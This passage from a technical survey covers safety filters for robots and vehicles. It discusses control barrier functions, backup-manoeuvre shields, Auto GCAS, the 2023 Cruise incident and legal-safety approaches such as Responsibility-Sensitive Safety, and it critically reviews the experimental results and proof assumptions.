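Changing the gain does not always make the inequality solvable. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies machines with linear dynamics and unlimited actuators that must stay outside an ellipsoid. For these machines, it gives an exact test of whether the inequality always has a solution, and proves that a candidate which fails with one gain fails with all of them. It also notes that testing several barriers separately does not establish that they work together. For example, if a barrier for the lorry ahead requires braking at 6 m/s² or more and a barrier for a van close behind permits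 at most 2 m/s², each can be satisfied alone but no command satisfies both.

### AEGIS: a barrier around a robot policy

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that adds a barrier function to a vision-language-action policy without retraining it. A vision-language model first identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, given the task and the scene. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS discards outlying points, fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest and places another ellipsoid around the robot's hand. The margin h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. A quadratic programme with a gain of 10 then corrects the policy's command in 0.356 ms per step.

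Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot arm does tabletop tasks with an obstacle in the way. When the robot could move and rotate its hand, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% with the policy alone to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because knocked-over obstacles had been blocking the targets. When the robot could move its hand but not rotate it, the collision-free share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

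Other researchers have found similar results. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in about 69% of episodes, and *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 64.69%.

Hu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the robot's hand and one obstacle, and they assume that the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They attribute the remaining collisions to two causes that the proof doesn't cover: the vision system sometimes picks the wrong object, misjudges its position or discards too many of its points, and the rest of the arm has no protection.

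Better vision would remove only some of these collisions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* tested a similar shield that protected only the hand. The collision rate was 31.31% with camera-based estimates of the obstacle's shape and position, and 21.94% with the exact values. Extending the shield to the wrist and forearm lowered the rate with exact values to 14.44%. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected, and whenever the quadratic programme had no solution, the robot carried out the policy's original command. The paper counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, so some of these collisions were slight.

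*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) protected the whole arm and whatever the robot was holding. It also used a broader test, which counted an episode as unsafe if any object not involved in the task moved more than 1 cm.

| What the shield protects | Obstacles considered | Safe episodes | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy alone) | None | 21.25% | 19.00% |
| Hand, as in AEGIS | One | 70.87% | 51.06% |
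| Hand and held object | All detected | 68.40% | 46.96% |
| Whole arm | All detected | 77.50% | 46.31% |
| Whole arm and held object | All detected | 97.38% | 59.38% |

Neither addition helped much without the other, because an arm that avoids every obstacle can still hit one with the carton it is carrying. The full system completed only about three in five tasks safely. One reason for such failures, which Hu and colleagues had already noticed, is that avoiding an obstacle can put the robot in positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where it behaves erratically.

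The full system's 97.38% is also measured, not guaranteed. Zhen and colleagues let the programme violate the barrier inequality, with a penalty, so that it always has a solution, but their proof applies only when the violation is zero.

Kim's criticism also applies to AEGIS. In its model, the hand moves at a speed proportional to the command, so it has no inertia and could always stop in time. The barrier function may be valid for this model, but proving that would do little to show that it works for a heavy arm moving fast. The simplification is more reasonable here than it would be for a car, because a fast low-level controller can make a real arm behave much like the model.

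### A neural network as the certificate

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to approximate the value V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, rather than guessing a formula. It reverses the sign used earlier, so zero or less means safe. A solver must then prove that every state the network labels safe satisfies the safety limits, and that one step of a fixed backup policy from that state leads to another state labeled safe.

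If the solver finds a counterexample, training continues. Clement and colleagues look for whole regions of bad states, while earlier methods corrected the network at individual ones. Searching for regions raised the certified share of the truly safe states from 49% to 70% for a six-variable robot arm. For a one-tenth-scale model racing car, the new method certified 62% in about 29 minutes, while the earlier method found no certificate within 150 minutes.

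The resulting shield replaces unsafe commands instead of solving a quadratic programme. It predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to and passes the command if V is zero or less there. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy, which steers the car towards the middle of the free space. The safety proof is the earlier induction argument, with the network's safe states as the control-invariant set.

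The researchers tested the car in a detailed physics simulator with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, disturbances and randomly placed obstacles. In five runs, the shielded car had no collisions. The unshielded controller crashed in all five, and the backup policy on its own crashed in four. The shield intervened in 58.2% of steps on average. The researchers also show two runs with a physical car, one on a clear track and one in which the car steered around six obstacles.

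Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so most of the case for this shield has to come from the proof. The proof assumes that a learned model of the car under the backup policy is exact within the certified set, but the model keeps the free space on each side constant as the car moves forward, and on a track with obstacles that space changes. This may help explain why the backup policy crashed so often, although under the proof's assumptions it keeps the car safe if it starts in any certified state. The proof also doesn't cover the car's braking when the predicted state fell outside the certified set.

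## Shields built on a backup manoeuvre

The shields described so far need a table, formula or neural network that covers the safe states in advance. Engineers can avoid most of that work by preparing a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. At each step, the shield then only has to check that the manoeuvre would still work after the policy's proposed action before allowing that action.

### Checking the escape by simulation

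Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turns this rule into an algorithm. Model predictive shielding needs a model of the machine's motion, a backup manoeuvre, and a known safe condition in which the backup can hold the machine for ever. For the car, that condition is standing still without touching the lorry. The shield repeats four operations:

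1. Simulate the policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup manoeuvre for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine reaches a known safe condition without a collision, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the next step of the backup manoeuvre.

The car is again 27.2 m from the lorry, travelling at 20 m/s. If the policy proposes coasting, the simulated car is 25.2 m away after a tenth of a second, then brakes for 2.5 seconds and stops 0.2 m short of the lorry, so the shield allows coasting. If the policy proposes +2 m/s², the simulated car hits the lorry, so the shield makes the real car brake instead. These decisions are the same as before, but nobody had to derive a stopping-distance formula. Hobbs and colleagues consider this an advantage when conditions change, because engineers only have to update the simulation instead of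 recomputing a stored safe set.

The shield always has a safe action available because it can fall back on a backup manoeuvre it has already checked. Suppose the backup would bring the machine to safety from its current state. If the proposed action passes the check, the backup will also work from the next state. If the action fails, the machine takes the first step of the backup instead, and the rest of the manoeuvre is still available. In both cases the machine can still reach safety from the next step and, by induction, from every later one, provided it starts in a known safe state.

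For the same reason, the shield can cope with a slow computer. If the simulation doesn't finish in time, the shield treats the action as unsafe and uses the backup.

The manoeuvre doesn't have to work everywhere, because the shield simulates it in each situation. A poor manoeuvre makes the shield reject more actions, but the shield still won't allow one that leads to a crash, provided its simulation is correct. Bastani therefore splits the backup into two parts. A recovery policy, which can be a neural network, steers the machine towards a resting state, and a simple controller is proven to keep it there.

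Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move slowly to the right while keeping a pole within about 9 degrees of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's safety rate fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe but hardly let the cart move, because it had to keep the cart within the small region covered by the proof. Bastani computed that region from an approximation of the cart's dynamics, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover this experiment.

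In model predictive shielding, the policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check, so a running robot that has begun to slow down doesn't have to stop completely. In other shields, called "latched", the backup stays in control until a separate release condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching abruptly between two controllers can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

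### Optimising the escape

A predictive safety filter searches for an escape instead of testing a prepared one. At each step, it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1)

subject to three conditions: the actions respect the machine's limits, every predicted state is collision-free, and the last state lies in a known safe set. The machine carries out u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again.

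If the car at 27.2 m is commanded to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter's solution is to accelerate at about 0.78 m/s² for one step and then brake fully. Model predictive shielding would have braked at 8 m/s² immediately. The difference is larger when a machine has several ways to avoid a collision. A filter that can also plan a lane change may let the car get too close to the lorry to stop safely, which a shield with only a braking manoeuvre would never allow.

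The filter can also store the last successful plan. If the solver fails at the next step, the machine carries out the second action of that plan, then the third, and so on until it reaches the known safe set. The induction argument is the same as before.

Optimising the manoeuvre takes more computation than simulating a fixed one, which takes time proportional to N. An optimiser may have to compare many sequences and can get stuck when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Bastani notes that early work on this approach concentrated on linear systems, for which the optimisation is manageable.

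### Backup barrier functions

A backup barrier function works like the evasive-manoeuvre barrier in the previous section, except that the escape lasts only T seconds and has to end in a known safe region. Its margin is the smaller of two numbers:

- the smallest clearance at any time during the escape
- how far inside the known safe region the escape ends.

The shield calculates how a small change in the machine's current state would shift each later point of the backup manoeuvre. It then applies the barrier inequality at each of those points and picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the inequality at all of them. In theory, the backup's own command always satisfies it. The machine need never perform the manoeuvre.

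The horizon T limits what this shield can allow. With T = 2 seconds, full braking can slow the car by at most 16 m/s. The shield would therefore treat 20 m/s as unsafe even on an empty road, because the simulated car would still be moving after 2 seconds. A longer horizon enlarges the safe set but takes more computation, and Hobbs and colleagues add that errors in the model matter more the further ahead it predicts.

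Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the known safe region while the machine runs, so that the horizon T can stay short. Their shield stores small balls of states along escapes it has already checked, and proves that the backup carries the machine from each ball to the next and finally into the original region. For example, once the shield has stored states around an escape from 16 m/s, a car at 20 m/s counts as safe if it can brake to one of those states, which takes about half a second. Uzun and Daş prove that the backup keeps the machine inside the enlarged region. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method used.

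### Escaping later instead of now

A shield that always requires an immediate escape can block a safe plan. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 26 m from a level crossing that occupies 15 m of road, with no train due. If the car holds its speed for one more step and then brakes, it stops on the rails, so model predictive shielding would make it brake at once. The car could never cross, because every crossing includes a moment when braking would leave it on the rails. But if it holds its speed for one second before braking, it stops 4 m beyond the crossing.

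A method called gatekeeper checks for such delayed escapes by simulating the policy for different lengths of time, each followed by the backup. It lets the policy continue if any of these combinations is safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. They also ran both methods and a backup barrier function in two simulated settings, with five trials each.

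In the first, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the backup was to change to an empty lane further over.

| Method | Hallway: time policy kept control | Hallway: goal reached | Motorway: time policy kept control |
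|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, whereas with gatekeeper it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then continued to the goal. Testing the possible delays in parallel took 1.3 ms on average in the hallway, about as long as model predictive shielding took.

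This freedom depends on longer predictions. In the hallway, gatekeeper predicted up to 10 seconds of motion under the policy and another 12 under the backup. Over 22 seconds, a pedestrian is harder to predict than a simulated obstacle that repeats the same motion.

### PS2-RL: learning the manoeuvre

A shield with a poor backup manoeuvre excludes much of the truly safe set, and a good manoeuvre is hard to design by hand for an agile drone. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) instead train the manoeuvre with a two-phase method called PS2-RL.

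The first phase starts from a small region around a steady motion, such as driving straight along the middle of a lane. A simple linear controller provably keeps the machine in this region. Reinforcement learning then trains a network to reach the region from elsewhere. If the machine arrives safely after n steps, the network's score is βⁿ, where β is slightly below 1. If it breaks a safety limit first or never arrives, the score is zero. With β = 0.99, arriving in 10 steps scores about 0.90 and arriving in 50 steps about 0.61, so the network learns to reach the region quickly.

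Only the small region needs a proof. The network can be wrong in many states without making the shield unsafe, because the shield simulates the network's escape from the current state and treats the state as safe only if the escape succeeds.

In the second phase, the learned manoeuvre stays fixed while a second policy learns the actual task. A backup barrier function built on the manoeuvre corrects every command from this policy. Training includes these corrections, so the policy learns to perform well within the limits.

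Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks whose target paths were designed to leave the permitted area. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line while tracking a wave that swung 2.5 m to either side. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while tracking a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m. The table gives typical path-following errors. Some error is unavoidable because part of each path is out of bounds.

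| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations, no shield | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Conventional barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed manoeuvre | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
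| PS2-RL, learned manoeuvre | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes per run. The last two rows differ only in whether the manoeuvre was learned. Learning it cut the vehicle's error by almost half and the quadrotor's by more than half. The learned manoeuvre succeeded from 84% of the quadrotor states that mattered for the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the success rates were 69.3% and 35.5%. Model predictive shielding also has a safety proof, but 2.2% of its vehicle episodes were unsafe. Yun and colleagues say only that this happened when the controller acted at sampled moments.

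Without the shield, the trained quadrotor policy was not safe in any episode. Adding the shield only after training made every episode safe, but the errors were 41% to 45% larger. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the second phase, which improves performance.

On one graphics processor, the quadrotor's backup manoeuvre took 40 minutes to train and the task policy took 12.75 hours. Once trained, the shielded policy needed 0.62 ms per decision. Adding two walls as obstacles, alongside the ceiling, nearly tripled the number of constraints and raised the time per decision to 0.82 ms, still with no violations. The quadrotor has ten state variables, which would be far too many for the grids used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. But PS2-RL needs an exact model without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a physical machine.

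### When the dynamics are unknown

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the exact model with a Gaussian process learned from recorded motion. Each prediction comes with an uncertainty estimate, which is larger where there is little data. The shield uses these predictions to compute an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the backup manoeuvre. The shield accepts the policy's action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a known safe region.

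This method can only limit the probability of harm. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step, so allowing one chance in 10,000 per step permits a total risk of up to 10% over 1,000 steps. The bound also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the errors closely follow a bell curve. The method starts with a backup controller and a safe region that someone has already verified, so the dynamics can't be entirely unknown.

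Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data, but there were none by the end. In seven of the ten tasks, the shield achieved the highest reward of any method with a perfect safety record.

One of those seven was Hopper, a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. Its safety record was perfect, but the shield overrode the policy at every step, and the robot collected its 1,000 points for staying upright. The backup controller could keep the robot upright only in a small region, so the shield could not let it hop.

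### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets

The best-known backup manoeuvre in service is the recovery flown by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulled the unconscious F-16 pilot out of a dive in 2016. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

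The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a simple, fixed response in advance, and that pilots trusted it because it matched their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine manoeuvres. When several are available, a common rule is to wait until only one still works and then use it.

The designers ranked preventing collisions last of their three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, doing no harm means that the system must never put the aircraft out of control or push it or the pilot past their limits. Not interfering means that pilots must still be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a system it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery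 or switch the system off.

This ranking means the system doesn't prevent some collisions, but pilots might otherwise not use it at all. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their responses, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

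Shapiro reports that in tests completed in 2010, the aircraft made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If these trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 0.2%. By May 2016, the system had made four saves in service. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These totals show that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require a count of the crashes it should have prevented and didn't.

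Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Even so, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took decades to arrive. Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003, he found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates.

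The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and asked the United States to speed up its version. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that tests of new flight software were under way that October.

### SafetyNet: a fallback on city streets

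In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 300 hours of expert driving and, in an early road test, let it control a car in downtown San Francisco. A layer of hand-written rules checked each planned path for predicted collisions and for motions the car couldn't perform, and replaced the paths that failed.

This layer is a simple check, but it reduced the network's collisions by 95%. It belongs with the measured improvements described at the start, because checking a planned path against predicted traffic doesn't prove that an escape will still be available afterwards.

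### When the safe condition isn't safe

Every method in this section depends on someone correctly identifying a safe condition. Level flight above the terrain is a good choice for a jet, but a safe condition is harder to identify for a car in a city, where even pulling over and stopping can injure someone.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis found that the taxi's software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, and that it was programmed to move the taxi out of traffic after a side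 impact. The pedestrian's legs were visible in images from a side camera, but the software didn't classify or track them.

Pulling over was a backup manoeuvre with a sensible goal, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A shield that simulated the manoeuvre using the software's picture of the street, which showed nobody under the car, would have approved it. The induction argument would not have helped either, because it starts from a safe state and the taxi was no longer in one after the first impact.

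Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a taxi would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Staying put is right when a person is under the car, but it would be wrong on a level crossing. A car therefore needs more than one backup manoeuvre and reliable information to choose between them. One precaution, suggested by Auto GCAS's rule against acting when a supporting system has failed, could be to forbid a car to move after any impact until its sensors have confirmed that nobody is underneath or in the way. If the car has stopped on the rails and can't confirm this, neither moving nor waiting is verified as safe, so no shield can guarantee that nobody will be hurt.

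## Collisions caused by others

No shield can prevent another driver from running into a stopped car. A moving car may also be unable to avoid a collision that others cause. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car surrounded by other cars on a wide road. If the others close in, it has nowhere to go. They conclude that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

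The worst-case games from earlier sections lead to the same conclusion. If the opponent can drive the other vehicles in any way, it can eventually cause contact from every state. The computer then deletes every state, so the largest control-invariant set is empty and the shield can't verify any action as safe, even standing still. Engineers who want a guarantee must either count fewer collisions as failures or assume that other people won't do certain things. Krasowski and colleagues observe that practitioners often weaken the specification in this way, to passive safety or legal safety.

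### Passive and legal safety

A machine is passively safe if it is always at rest before any contact, though others may still run into it. The guarantee depends on a limit on how fast others can move, but it doesn't require them to obey any rules. Suppose a pedestrian ahead could walk towards the car at 2 m/s. Braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, in which the pedestrian covers 5 m, so the car needs 30 m of clear road instead of 25 m. If another car could approach at 20 m/s, the distance needed would be 75 m.

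Mitsch and colleagues, whose braking rule was described earlier, also proved passive safety for ground robots. They added a stricter version called passive friendly safety, in which the robot must also leave others enough room to avoid a collision. A car that stops one metre in front of a cyclist riding at 8 m/s satisfies passive safety but not passive friendly safety, because the cyclist can't brake in that distance.

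Passive safety is too strict for ordinary traffic, because a car travelling at 20 m/s beside another can't stop before its neighbour swerves into it. It can also be too weak, because a stationary car on a motorway is often not safe, as Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*.

Legal safety means the machine causes no collision as long as others obey stated rules. It allows a car to drive beside another at speed, because the rules forbid the other car from swerving. If the other car swerves anyway, the guarantee no longer applies.

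### A following distance with a proof

The best-known version of legal safety is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. A driver who had to prepare for everything others might do could not drive at all, so the law expects drivers to guard only against reasonable worst cases. RSS has five rules:

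1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have right of way.
4. Take extra care wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

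d_min = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_lead)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_lead. The table shows the calculation for two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s².

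| Term | What it measures | b_own = 4 m/s² | b_own = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel at the current speed before braking | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| aρ²/2 | Extra travel from accelerating meanwhile | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) | Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.13 m | 36.75 m |
| −v_f²/(2b_lead) | Front car's braking distance | −25.00 m | −25.00 m |
| d_min | Smallest safe gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

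Most of the gap comes from the difference between the two braking values. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a lorry, the rear car would need 65.4 m when braking at 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a choice between soundness and usefulness. A high value for b_lead covers more of what real cars might do, but an extremely high value means treating every moving car ahead as stationary, which would stop traffic from flowing normally.

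The formula works only if the front car may brake at least as hard as the rear one. Otherwise the cars could touch while both are still moving. Pek and Althoff use a separate formula for that case in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. It may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move until the gap is safe. The proof is again by induction. The gap is still safe just before it becomes too small, and a safe gap is by definition long enough for this response to prevent contact even if the front car brakes as hard as allowed. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without contact, and the argument repeats from there.

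Under RSS, the car in front has no duty to make room for the car behind. This avoids the conflict described in the section on barrier functions, where a car had to brake hard to avoid a lorry ahead but only gently to avoid being hit by a van close behind. RSS makes the van's driver responsible for that gap, so a car can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each car ahead and obey the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change to the rules, such as requiring the front car to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind, could bring such conflicts back.

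The safe gap between two cars heading towards each other assumes that both will brake, and that the one on the wrong side of the road will brake harder. If each is travelling at 20 m/s, with assured braking of 4 m/s² for the car in its proper lane and 6 m/s² for the other, the safe gap is 112.4 m. The safety case for a shield that relies on this distance therefore depends on the other driver's braking.

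Pek and Althoff object that RSS has no formal specification, which makes it hard to check a car's planned path against it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar criticism and restates the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of the objection. It formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proves that the rules for braking and following prevent collisions, and translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

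### Predicting every legal move

Set-based online verification is another way to provide legal safety. While the car drives, the shield calculates every place other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested an early version on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) developed it into a shield that works with any planner.

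The rules come mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. The prediction assumes that drivers don't reverse in their lane, leave the road or enter an oncoming lane. It also assumes that they keep a safe distance when following or merging, and stop accelerating at a set multiple of the speed limit. Pedestrians may use a narrow strip at the edge of the road, but may cross only roughly at right angles and not in front of passing vehicles. Physical limits on speed and acceleration apply to everyone.

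Even with these rules, the predicted regions grow quickly. A car at 10 m/s that can speed up or brake at 5 m/s² could be anywhere within a 5 m stretch of road after one second and a 20 m stretch after two, ignoring speed limits. A comfortable ten-second plan will therefore usually run into one of these regions. Pek's shield verifies only the beginning of the plan and adds an escape to it:

1. Predict the region that each road user could occupy at each moment.
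2. Follow the planner's intended path to the last point from which an escape exists.
3. From there, plan a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every region and ends in a state where the car can remain safe for ever.
4. If this succeeds, let the car follow the combined path. Otherwise, keep to the last path that passed.

Like gatekeeper, this method lets the policy continue for a while before the backup takes over, but its fail-safe trajectory has to work for every legal movement of everyone nearby.

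Leaving a traffic rule out of the prediction enlarges the regions where other road users might be, so the shield becomes more cautious but stays safe. Each rule that engineers add gives the car more room but makes its safety depend on other road users obeying that rule. If someone visibly breaks a rule, the shield stops applying it to them and enlarges their region.

Pek tried the shield on traffic recorded in and around Munich. In one scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. The shield required every fail-safe trajectory to stop either before or beyond the junction, so it held the car back until a cyclist had passed and then let it turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. When Pek replaced the planner with one that ignored all other road users, the shield still prevented collisions, although the car braked at 6 m/s² at one point. Because these scenes replayed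 recordings, the other road users could not respond to the simulated car.

Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a real BMW. In some of them, the planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car never had a collision. The experiments show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but not how it would cope with traffic, because the obstacles were foam dummies or existed only in the car's software.

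Pek and Althoff applied the shield to recordings of a person driving a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic to find out how often it would intervene. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They judged 47 of these failures to be justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road.

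The other 54 failures were false alarms. Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction caused 33, solver errors caused 14, and one vehicle that drove off the edge of the map caused 7. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

### When another driver breaks the rules

A shield also needs to respond sensibly after someone else breaks the rules its proof depends on. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a motorway shield that relaxes its constraints when this happens. It uses a quadratic programme to find the acceleration and turning rate closest to the policy's command. The constraints cover the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, the edges of the lane or road, the speed limit and the grip of the tyres.

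Suppose a car cuts in so closely that the gap ahead is 5 m too short. The shield normally requires the car to restore a broken constraint within one time step of 0.04 seconds. Here that would mean enlarging the margin at 125 m/s, so the programme has no solution. The shield then makes two changes:

- For the car behind, it no longer requires a safe distance, only that the two cars don't touch.
- For constraints that the car already violates, it lowers the gain, which sets how quickly the car must restore the margin. The programme penalises this, so the shield lowers the gain no more than it has to.

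At a gain of zero, the car only has to stop the shortfall from growing. This gives the shield a reasonable response to an illegal cut-in but doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

Wang took 3,000 scenarios from recorded traffic on German motorways, set 30% aside for testing, and trained policies on the rest. A second test used interactive scenarios in SUMO, a traffic simulator. During training, some policies received an added penalty whenever the shield changed an action.

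| Policy | Recorded: collisions | Recorded: goal reached | SUMO: collisions | SUMO: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3.07% | 83.36% | 0.89% | 88.01% |
| Shield | 0% | 93.22% | 0% | 68.78% |
| Shield and penalty | 0% | 88.11% | 0% | 82.42% |
| Trained with shield, then shield removed | 29.27% | 47.74% | 4.49% | 35.33% |
| Trained with shield and penalty, then shield removed | 4.33% | 89.95% | 0.77% | 81.75% |

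Wang's conclusion that the shielded policy reaches its goal as often as the unshielded one holds for the recorded traffic but not for SUMO, where the shield without the penalty lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. The SUMO test is more relevant to a car that has to share the road with others, because it is interactive. Adding the penalty recovered most of the loss and made the policy much less dependent on the shield.

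The collision-free tests are weak evidence of safety on a real motorway, where brakes differ and sensors take time to respond, because Wang simplified the safe distance by assuming instant reactions and equally strong brakes. Under these assumptions, two cars at the same speed need no gap at all, whereas the RSS example above required 22 m or 40.4 m. Wang also acknowledges that the worst case for cars merging illegally is not formally correct.

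A later design by Wang and Althoff uses set-based prediction instead. It changes an unsafe trajectory to the closest safe one, and the policy then plans again from the new state.

### Blame is not harm

Pek and colleagues also published their method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. A press release on the Scimex page *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* described the method as always finding an accident-free path, provided other road users drive legally. The Science Media Centre collected reactions from experts, several of whom objected to that condition. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex said it would be "cold comfort" to victims' families that the car hadn't strictly caused a crash if it could have avoided it by expecting people to behave as they really do. John McDermid of the University of York doubted that the public would accept a car that stuck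 to its path because the other driver was at fault.

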